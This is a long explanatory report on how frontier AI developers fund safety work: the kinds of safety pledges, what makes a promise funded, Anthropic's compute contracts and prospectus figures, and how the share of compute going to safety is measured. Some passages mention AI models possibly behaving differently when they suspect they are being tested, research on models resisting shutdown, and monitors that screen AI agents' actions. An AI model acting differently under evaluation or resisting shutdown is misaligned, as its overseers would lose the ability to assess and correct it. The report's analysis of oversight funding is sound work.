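# How AI developers pay for safety work, and what happens to safety commitments that have no budget

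## What AI developers have promised, and what makes a promise funded

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023 most of them have promised to do safety work, meaning research and engineering to keep their models from causing serious harm. That work takes money, staff and compute, or computing power (mostly specialised chips and the time they run). A developer needs compute to train new models, study existing ones and run them for customers, and a chip doing one of these jobs is unavailable for the others. The economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) splits a company's compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so any extra compute for safety has to come out of one of the other two.

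Capability work aims to make models able to do more. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this work now includes handing a growing share of the company's AI development to its own models, which speeds up the building of later ones. Safety work includes alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers and users intend), monitoring, safeguards against misuse and tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers rarely publish what it costs. One exception is an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, in which nine AI agents ran a safety research project by themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents worked for more than 800 hours in total, used about $18,000 of compute and closed 97 percent of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. Safety work can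 also be a running cost. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent in compute overhead.

Some work advances both safety and capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) lists this method among the company's techniques for aligning AI. The same training also turns a program that merely continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, which is what customers pay for. A developer can record the spending as either safety or capability work, so two companies with identical spending could report very different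 safety shares. The overlap also matters in Gan's model. Among the fixed-share rules tested there, committing compute before anyone knows how well safety research works sacrifices little, unless the safety work also advances capability.

### Four kinds of promise

A resource pledge names an amount or share of money, staff or compute. The best-known one is OpenAI's of July 2023: 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, for the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. (Fortune (2024) later reported, from about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team OpenAI formed for this work never received that compute.)

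A conditional promise takes effect only when a model crosses a set threshold. If the model can do X, the company applies safeguard Y or stops. Most such promises are in safety frameworks, the policies that state which capabilities a developer considers dangerous and what protections they require. Under OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, since revised, the company scored each model's risk after safeguards. It could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below, and continue developing it only if it scored "high" or below. The rule appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

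A conditional promise costs a company nothing when it signs, but the safeguards must be ready by the time a model crosses the threshold set in the promise. A company that has not paid for them in advance has in effect promised to stop, and so to give up the income from a model it has already spent heavily to train. Conditional promises therefore affect budgets even though they contain no figures.

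Promises of procedure commit a company to test, publish or report. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to "red-team" their models (attack them deliberately to find failures), publish a report with each significant release and reward outsiders who find vulnerabilities. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreed to let four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its systems from inside the company. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors may see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, and talk to the responsible engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Procedures also take staff time and compute, but the promises seldom fix how much, so a company can claim to have tested a model whether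 it spent an afternoon or three months on it.

Finally, developers promise money to outsiders. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) created to fund independent alignment research.

Large charitable pledges are easy to confuse with this last kind. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a "public benefit fund", subject to shareholder approval. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) describes a fund for donations, with the labour market as one focus. The fund is not a safety budget, whatever its value. OpenAI's charitable foundation is a more mixed case. OpenAI expects it to invest at least $1 billion over a year across life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", but that total alone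 does not commit a specific amount to safety.

### The main commitments by date

- 5 July 2023: OpenAI makes its compute pledge.
- 21 July 2023: Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agree to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies join in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. Fortune (2023) noted at the time that the text left open who would audit the companies or hold them to account.
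- From 2023 onward: Developers publish safety frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both date from 2023.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Those without a safety framework undertake to publish one by the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. More organisations sign later.
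- September 2026: Chief executives of Nvidia, Meta and other technology companies sign an accord at the White House. It encourages internal controls on models during training, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and an independent oversight committee.

### Five features of a funded promise

In this report, a funded commitment includes a quantity of resources, the total that the quantity is a share of, a period, a person responsible for supplying the resources, and a way for someone else to check. An unfunded commitment is a promise of safety work with no identified budget, period or responsible person.

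The size of a percentage pledge depends on the total it applies to. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", which was a fixed amount in July 2023. The South China Morning Post reported the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which on a natural reading is far more. If a company holds 100 units of compute on the day of its pledge and acquires another 900 over the following four years, a fifth of the original 100 is 20 units, while a fifth of the full 1,000 is 200.

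Supplying a team's resources is also a separate responsibility from using them. OpenAI named its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to co-lead its new team's research. In the announcement, OpenAI did not say who had to provide the compute or how outsiders could confirm that the team had received it.

Outsiders can check whether a safety promise is funded without seeing the company's accounts. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists facts that developers could disclose under the Seoul commitments, including which internal groups and outside bodies evaluate a model, what resources they have, and how many weeks or months they get. A short disclosure of these facts would show the amount of resources, the time allowed and the group responsible, though perhaps not a named person.

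OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project passes most of the test. The grant is $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) for the fund's current round, roughly a fifth of a total that exceeds £27 million. OpenAI did not state what fraction of its own spending, on safety or overall, the grant represents. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* names UK AISI as the body that directs the money and Renaissance Philanthropy as a helper in administering it, but names no individual who answers for payment. The grant does best on the check, because outsiders can compare OpenAI's account with one published by the recipient. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* confirms the £5.6 million and announces the first 60 projects.

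The test measures whether a promise has resources behind it that others can trace. It is easier to pass when the sum is small and goes to someone else in one transfer. The test does not measure whether the resources are adequate to the problem, and $7.5 million would be inadequate.

Paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments does not meet the test for a funded promise. The signatories undertook to carry out their risk assessments and safeguards by, among other things, "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so". The wording reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives no amount, total or period. It requires companies to assign responsibility but doesn't identify anyone who holds it. The next paragraph promises public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree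 disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies are likely to regard their budgets and compute allocations as commercially sensitive. Each company also decides for itself what counts as "sufficient", which makes the promise very hard to break. The neighbouring promise to "continually invest" in better risk management is just as hard to break, since any spending above zero would satisfy it.

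### Kept, deferred, narrowed, withdrawn

Critics and companies often argue about whether a promise "still stands" when they mean different things by the phrase. Suppose a developer promises its safety researchers 1,000 chips for two years, starting in January. It keeps the promise if the researchers get the chips on those terms. It defers the promise if it still says it will supply the chips but moves the start to the following January. It narrows the promise if it changes the content, for example by supplying only 400 chips, or by supplying all 1,000 but now counting the filtering of customers' requests as safety research. It withdraws the promise if it declares that the promise no longer holds.

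Deferral is the hardest of these to pin down, because it depends on a date. A developer that never named a starting month can't be late, and it can keep repeating the promise for years without supplying any chips. A small example comes from the Alignment Project, which is run by a government body, not a developer. When UK AISI announced the 60 projects, it wrote that applications for the next round would open in the summer. It later wrote on the fund's page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, but that it expected to run other academic grant programmes. Without a new date or sum, outsiders can't tell whether UK AISI has deferred, narrowed or withdrawn the second round. OpenAI's grant is unaffected, because OpenAI had tied it to the current round.

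Some commitments also specify when they end or how companies can change them. The White House signatories intended theirs to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly, so a company that narrows its safety framework and gives its reasons may still be within the Seoul terms. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates accountability under these voluntary schemes as "failing" because companies report on themselves without external verification and revise their commitments unilaterally. The criticism is fair about who decides, but an announced revision, unlike an unannounced budget cut, at least leaves a dated text that readers can compare with the old one.

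### When there is no public record

Often a company has published nothing that would establish any of the four outcomes. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the largest attempt to score those commitments, shows how large these gaps in disclosure are. It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

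The 53 percent figure reflects what companies documented publicly, so it isn't a rate of compliance. A company scored zero on an indicator whenever the search found no sufficient public document, even if it had done the work. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories had never promised to publish evidence of what they did. This limitation matters most for security. The average score for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would want to copy) was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them may protect their weights badly. Others may have good reason not to describe their defences to potential attackers, and a few largely don't develop models at all. High scores don't necessarily show that the commitments changed anything, since a company can document work it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues conclude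 that future commitments should specify what counts as completion and let the public verify it.

A promise to publish is the exception. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from around March 2025, lists seven signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not yet published a safety framework. Four of them, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, were among the original sixteen signatories and had agreed to publish one by the French summit in February 2025. Those four missed the deadline, whatever safety work they were doing in private.

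## How a developer divides money, staff and computing power

No frontier developer has published how it decides who gets how many chips. The fullest account of the money comes from Anthropic, which had to file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It filed the prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026, about a month after reporters saw a confidential draft. The prospectus documents what Anthropic spends and which contracts it has signed. It contains far less about internal decisions, so any account of those has to rest partly on inference.

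Compute is the largest cost. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of this, or 58 percent, on computing capacity, about three times as much as in 2024. The remaining $5.3 billion covered everything else, including salaries and marketing.

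### Buying capacity years ahead

A developer orders most of its computing power long before knowing exactly how it will use it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the main contracts in the October prospectus.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2bn | Five-year leases | Only on default |
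| Google and other suppliers of the same chips | $125–150bn (estimate) | Delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5bn | 2026–2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | 2026–2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | 2026–2033 | On breach, or for undelivered capacity |
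| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | On breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Partly |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20bn | From 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |

Press totals for these contracts range from about $450 billion to about $800 billion, because reporters counted different things. The Wall Street Journal's figure of around $450 billion, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, covers cloud computing agreements and appears to leave out the Broadcom leases. Reuters took its $518 billion figure from the September draft. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* lists amounts for six partners that add up to this total: $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion for AMD. By October Anthropic had enlarged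 some of these deals and disclosed others. Tom's Hardware totaled the new list at $782–807 billion, a range that mixes guaranteed minimums with upper limits and estimates.

Anthropic left its total blank in October and filled it in a week later. The latest figure, from an amendment of 10 November, is $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Much of that spending runs to 2045, so the total isn't directly comparable with Reuters' figure for a single decade. A more useful figure is the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, which is slightly more than Anthropic would bring in over a year at its latest quarterly revenue of $17 billion.

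Decisions of this size presumably belong to the chief executive, the finance staff and the board, although Anthropic has not described the process. The size of an order depends on forecasts of what customers will buy and what future models will need. Anthropic attributes its recent rise in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. If a forecast omits a safety team's needs, the team may therefore find that all the chips are already assigned when they arrive. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic leased a whole data centre with more than 220,000 chips from SpaceX and said it would use the capacity mainly to relax customers' usage limits. A developer can still buy extra compute at short notice, but usually at a higher price per unit.

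Compute spending also grows so fast that a safety budget can rise and still shrink as a share of the total. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Anthropic's total compute bill for the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times what it had been a year earlier. If a company gives safety work 10 of its 100 units of compute, and over the next year the total grows 2.4-fold while the safety allotment grows by half, safety's share falls from 10 percent to about 6 percent, or 15 units out of 240.

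OpenAI operates on a similar scale. It expected to spend around $45 billion on servers in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits 200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. Its total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which gives a second-hand account of OpenAI's audited statement.

### Customers, training and research

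A developer has to divide its computing power among customers, training and research. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Its accounts show the split only roughly. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.38 billion of that on serving customers, at most 27 percent of the total, compared with up to 44 percent a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

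That $5.93 billion includes safety research, and the cost of serving customers probably includes monitoring their use for dangerous requests, but neither is listed separately.

Other researchers use most of the compute that safety research might get. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other development work rather than to the final training runs of released models. Much safety research also consists of experiments, so it probably competes with this work for the same computing time.

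Compute used for research can't be sold to customers, and Anthropic told investors that customer demand consistently exceeds its available compute. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.29 billion in revenue on $2.38 billion of serving costs, or nearly $7 for every dollar. If that ratio held for the next customer, a safety experiment that used $1 million of compute would cost the company almost $7 million in lost sales. The true loss is probably smaller, since a company short of chips can turn away its least valuable requests first. A capability experiment carries the same cost, but its backers can point to the income from a better model, while safety researchers have a harder time putting a figure on the benefits of their work.

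### Requests from teams, and hiring

The least public information is available about how individual teams get resources. A safety team might, for example, want 500 chips for six weeks to find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic has good reason to want the answer, since its draft prospectus described models' possible awareness of its evaluations as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

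The request can still fail. A research manager can refuse it, as Fortune's unnamed sources said happened at OpenAI, or approve it but queue it behind a late training run. The team might get only 100 of the 500 chips it asked for and run an experiment too small to settle the question, or get all 500 and lose them in the third week because a release has slipped. These last three cases are inferred from the fact that any company that shares scarce chips among many teams has to rank their jobs. They also leave less evidence than a refusal, because nobody has to announce a deferral when a job sits in a queue for four months.

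Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive AI talent and safety, Wang and Soni report. It called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and the returns on them unclear. The statement is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies write the risk section of a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, which gives them a reason to mention every possible strain. The three items also overlap, since computing power and talent are the main inputs to safety work.

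Anthropic held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi's commentary. A few more experiments at $1 million each would barely reduce that sum, although the compute contracts will draw on it heavily. Anthropic is limited more by the number of chips running today and the number of people who know how to use them. It did not disclose its safety spending in the draft, but it has said separately that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research compute in a sample week in July.

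Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Safety and capability researchers both train and study large models, so they often have the same skills, and managers on each side are likely to want the same candidates. A safety team also needs new staff and chips at the same time. If the company approves ten new researchers but no extra compute, they will spend much of their time waiting for chips. AI agents that do research could ease the shortage of people, but they also run on chips, so a team's compute allocation would matter even more.

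### Reporting lines and where safety staff sit

When two teams want the same chips, someone above both has to choose. At Anthropic, management runs the company day to day under a board that must weigh shareholders' interests against the public benefit named in the company's charter. That legal duty sets no minimum for safety work. Boards rarely decide on individual experiments, so a manager much closer to the teams usually makes the choice.

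A safety team's reporting line affects who settles its disputes over money, staff and computing power. If the head of safety reports to the head of research, the person who settles a dispute is also responsible for delivering the next model. The chief executive may then see only a single research budget, with the disagreement already resolved. If the head of safety reports directly to the chief executive, the chief executive hears the dispute but also has to worry about revenue. Neither arrangement removes the conflict of interest, but direct access makes it harder for a chief executive to say later that nobody raised the problem.

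Companies can also choose between a separate safety team and safety staff spread across all teams. OpenAI formed a separate team for controlling highly capable AI in 2023, then dissolved it in May 2024 and moved the remaining members into its other research groups.

Spreading safety staff across teams has advantages. A safety researcher who sits with the people training a model can object to a flawed training method the week they propose it. A separate safety team may not hear about it until months later, when the method is harder to change, and everyone else may come to treat safety as that team's job. Some safety work, such as building safeguards into a product, is hard to do from outside the product team.

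Funding for a separate safety team, though, is much easier to protect and check. Suppose 100 safety researchers work in one department with 5,000 chips. If the company takes away 2,000 chips, the department's head knows the same day and can complain. If the same 100 people are spread across 20 product and research teams, each answers to a manager who has a deadline and can borrow a few weeks of their time. The company can keep reporting 100 safety staff while the hours they spend on safety fall by half. A company could combine the two approaches by placing staff in other teams while a central safety department controls their time and compute. The safety budget would still be measurable, but the arrangement would cause some friction with those teams' managers.

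### Contracts and promises

The compute contracts limit all these later choices. About 80 percent of the $518 billion in the September draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. CNA quotes Anthropic as saying of its agreement with Google, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." A developer owes no one a similar payment for safety research it promised but didn't do.

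Companies do not record every compute contract as a debt. US accounting standards define a liability as a present obligation to transfer an economic benefit. A lease of chips generally becomes a liability when the owner makes the equipment available. An order for next year's cloud capacity is not normally a liability, because the supplier has not delivered anything yet. The company discloses large orders like this in the notes to its accounts and records the cost as the capacity arrives. Like safety promises, much of the $900.9 billion is therefore probably not on Anthropic's balance sheet, but investors can see the total and suppliers can sue for the money.

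A company can't owe money to its own research department, so a voluntary promise to spend more on its own safety research normally appears neither among the liabilities in its financial statements nor in the notes. International accounting standards, which US companies such as Anthropic don't use in their domestic filings, are somewhat broader. They recognise certain obligations that arise from a published policy or a specific public statement, if it leads others to reasonably expect the company to act. But they exclude future operating costs, including research budgets, because a company can avoid those by changing its plans.

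A company that unconditionally promises a gift to another organisation generally has to record the expense when it makes the promise. Depending on the terms, OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project could therefore count as a liability until OpenAI paid it, but its far larger pledge of compute to its own researchers could not, because that promise was internal. A developer that wanted to bind itself could sign a contract for safety work with an outside body that has the right to enforce it.

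The contrast matters most if business worsens. Usage-based sales made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer, so customers can cut their spending quickly while the compute bills stay the same. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors slower growth could strain its liquidity. Managers in that position have to cut spending that no contract protects, such as hiring, marketing and research. This includes both safety and capability research, but managers can justify capability research by the future sales it may bring.

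A slump might also help some safety work. If customers buy less than Anthropic expected, the company will have idle chips that it has already paid for and cannot return. Safety experiments were so expensive during the boom because they used chips that could have served paying customers. In a slump, those lost sales would largely disappear, and the company would have to pay for little more than staff and any extra running costs. Non-cancellable contracts could therefore leave safety researchers with more compute just as the company stops hiring them. A manager would still have to decide whether to give them the idle chips, since capability researchers would want them too.

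### Work that a release depends on

Safety work is easiest to fund when a product can't launch without it. Anthropic said in the draft prospectus that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. If its safety framework requires a test for dangerous capabilities before release, the manager responsible for the launch needs that test as much as the safety team does. The testing then has a deadline, a fairly predictable scope and the support of a powerful manager.

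The cost of delay explains the sponsor's interest. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter is about $185 million a day. If a new model raised that by 5 percent, each day of delay would cost about $9 million, so the company could sensibly pay several million dollars for extra chips that finished the tests a day sooner. It also has a financial reason to shorten the tests, so a required test gets funding but may not get enough time.

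Safety research that isn't tied to a release is easier to put off than pre-release testing. A study of how to control models that might exist in three years, for example, has an uncertain result and no launch date, so delaying it by a month does the company no immediate harm. The same is true the next month, and reasonable delays can add up to a year without anyone deciding against the research. A developer that funds pre-release testing well may therefore still neglect the work its later models will need.

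Companies reply that safety also sells products and lowers costs. Anthropic wrote in the draft that it believes "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, told Observer that responsible development has commercial value because unsafe or unreliable results can be costly for businesses that use AI in important decisions. Failures can also damage the developer's own brand and finances, a risk Anthropic lists in the prospectus. Anthropic has accepted at least one delay on these grounds. It disclosed that it had put off training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

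The reply is strongest for harms that customers can notice and trace to the product. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its clients' data. It has much less reason to pay for research on whether a future model might resist being shut down, because everyone would benefit, including the bank's competitors and people who bought nothing. Walter gave his judgement of what buyers need, but neither he nor Anthropic gave figures for how much extra buyers pay for safety.

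Anthropic also argues more broadly that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* calls this the central paradox of the company's vision, since more powerful models are also more likely to act in unexpected ways. The argument has some merit, because researchers need advanced models to study how they fail. But it is a poor guide to dividing a budget, because it supports almost any request for a larger training run. A manager who accepts it can approve the run on safety grounds without giving the safety team's own request any higher priority.

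## How much of the resources goes to safety work

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier developer that has published the share of its research compute going to safety. For other companies, most of the public evidence is counts that outsiders made from staff profiles and publications. Averaging these figures or ranking companies by them would be a mistake, because each is a share of something different: one company's research compute, the employees of four companies, or the posts and papers on three websites.

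### Anthropic's sample week

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic on 17 September 2026, estimates that about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of that work. The 6 percent is a share of research compute only, which excludes the chips that serve customers.

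Anthropic gave a second figure, about 12 percent, and news outlets disagree about what it measures. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported for Reuters that safety's share rose to 12 percent in research carried out by AI. Infobae interpreted the figure the same way, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* apparently did too, though their wording is looser. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reported that AI-driven research made up 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute, which would make the figure a measure of automation rather than safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported for Bloomberg that 6 to 12 percent of computing resources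 went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

Soni's version is the most likely. Ghaffary also reports that the 12 percent is a safety share. Soni and Business Today report that Anthropic called its figures conservative, which Soni attributes to how the company classified work that serves both safety and capability. That explanation makes sense for two safety shares, but not for a measure of how much compute AI agents used. However, all these reporters worked from the same post, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent reports would be. EconoTimes' version is also plausible, because EconoTimes reported that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company considering such a limit would want to know how much the agents use now.

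Suppose research used 100 units of compute, 6 of them for safety. If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven research used 12 of the 100 units, and outsiders don't know how many of those 12 went to safety. If Soni is right, 12 percent of the compute in AI-driven research went to safety, whatever the total was. If that total was 25 units, 3 of them went to safety. The other 3 safety units came from the remaining 75, so safety's share of the remaining research was only 4 percent. Until the meaning of the 12 percent is certain, the 6 percent is the safer figure to use.

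Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI research. According to Mint, the company worked that out from internal records such as Slack messages, so it is a share of tasks rather than compute and measures something different from the two earlier numbers.

### Work that serves both purposes

Soni reports that Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. The effect of this rule depends on how much mixed work there is. Suppose a company uses 50 units of compute on research: 3 clearly on safety, 43 clearly on capability, and 4 on projects that serve both equally. Under Anthropic's rule, it would report 3 units of safety work, or 6 percent of its research. For the same research, it would report 5 units, or 10 percent, if it split the mixed projects evenly, and 7 units, or 14 percent, if it counted them all as safety.

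The rule makes 6 percent a low estimate with respect to evenly balanced projects, but it helps less with projects that lean one way. Someone has to judge, for example, that a method for training models to follow instructions is 60 percent about safety, and a company that wants to look careful has a reason to round up. Anthropic has published the rule, but outsiders would need a list of projects to check how the company applied it.

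Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter rule that counts any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, give a reason to count too much rather than too little. They want a definition that regulators or companies could use to limit capability research, and such a limit would give companies an incentive to relabel capability projects. Missing a capability project would let AI progress continue under another label, while wrongly including a harmless one would only use up some of the company's allowance for capability research.

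That makes sense for a limit on capability research, but it would be a poor measure of effort on safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would almost certainly count as capability research, and so would a study that made models more honest and also somewhat better at their work. Dean and Larsen's rule could not give a higher safety share than Anthropic's, and would probably give a lower one.

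### Whether the week was typical

A developer's compute use changes from week to week, which can change the share that goes to safety even when nobody changes the safety budget. Suppose safety work uses 3 of 50 research units, or 6 percent. The next week, a large training run starts on newly delivered chips and adds 25 units to the research total. Safety work still uses 3 units, but its share drops to 4 percent. Testing before a release has the opposite effect. If the company moves 2 of the original 50 units from capability experiments to safety tests, safety's share rises to 10 percent, then falls back after the release.

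Anthropic chose its week and published the result two months later, when it could have known how other weeks compared. Nothing suggests that it picked a flattering one. It plans to publish the measures regularly, which would show how much the share varies. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks that covers all the compute used since the last one, so that a developer couldn't choose which week to report.

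### Research compute and total compute

Safety work done with research compute makes up a larger share of that compute than of the company's total. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 50 to serve customers and 50 for research. If safety work gets 6 percent of the research compute, it gets 3 units, or 3 percent of the total. Suppose the company also uses 2 of the 50 customer units to monitor requests for misuse. If it counts that monitoring as safety work, safety work gets 5 units, or 5 percent of the total.

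| What the company counts as safety | What it divides by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units of research | 50 units of research | 6% |
| 3 units of research | 100 units in total | 3% |
| 3 units of research and 2 of monitoring | 100 units in total | 5% |
| 3 units of research and 2 of monitoring | 50 units of research | 10% |

The first three rows are correct. The last is wrong because the 2 units of monitoring aren't part of the 50 units of research, but a reader who saw only "10 percent" couldn't tell.

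Anthropic devotes more of its compute to research than this invented company does. Its accounts suggest that training, research and its own use of its models took 66 to 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. If the July safety share applied to that spending, safety work took 4.0 to 4.4 percent of all compute spending, or about $360 million to $390 million, a little over 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the same period.

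This calculation is rough because it applies a share from one week in July to a half-year that ended in June, assumes that safety researchers' chips cost as much per unit as everyone else's, and treats all of the company's own use of its models as research. It still gives a sense of scale. Hundreds of millions of dollars is a lot to spend on safety research by the standards of universities or charities, but it is a small part of what Anthropic spends.

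The press accounts don't make clear whether the 6 percent includes monitoring. Infobae's examples of safety work don't mention it, while Ghaffary describes the whole figure as monitoring. Monitoring probably takes more than a trivial amount of resources. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents do research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time, and that a monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards. OpenAI put the overhead of its own new monitoring at about 20 percent, so a company's reported safety share could change a lot depending on whether it counts monitoring.

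Dean and Larsen would avoid the problem by listing each use of compute separately. In their invented example of a disclosure, capability research takes 64 percent of compute, serving customers 21 percent (including 2 percentage points that also feed into training), safeguard classifiers (models that check for misuse) 4 percent, and other research 4 percent. The remaining 7 percent is idle chips. If all the "other research" were safety work, the company could truthfully report that safety gets 4 percent of its compute, 8 percent counting the classifiers, or about 6 percent of its research compute. The true shares could be lower, because research that doesn't improve capabilities might include some ordinary product development.

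Gan's economic model starts from an imaginary company that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Gan took these shares from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not from any company's records. The 5 percent is a share of all compute. As a share of research compute, it is 5 units out of 55, or 9 percent, which is more than the 6 percent Anthropic reported. A company could likewise meet or miss a proposed 5 percent minimum depending on which total is used.

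### Counting people

The best-known count of safety staff comes from a Bloomberg Opinion column of March 2026. After OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to provide their numbers, the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, which identified 373 people working full time on safety at the four companies. That was at most 3.4 percent of their estimated total of more than 11,000 employees.

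Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It defined safety work broadly, including security and protecting users' mental health as well as alignment. It also considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Some of these people may not be employees, which would raise the count. But the search could easily have missed a full-time alignment researcher with an uninformative LinkedIn profile, and the columnist acknowledged that it had probably overlooked relevant staff at each company.

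OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" the true number, because safety was part of all its key teams' work. OpenAI described its safety teams as large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. None of the three gave its own figure. xAI didn't respond.

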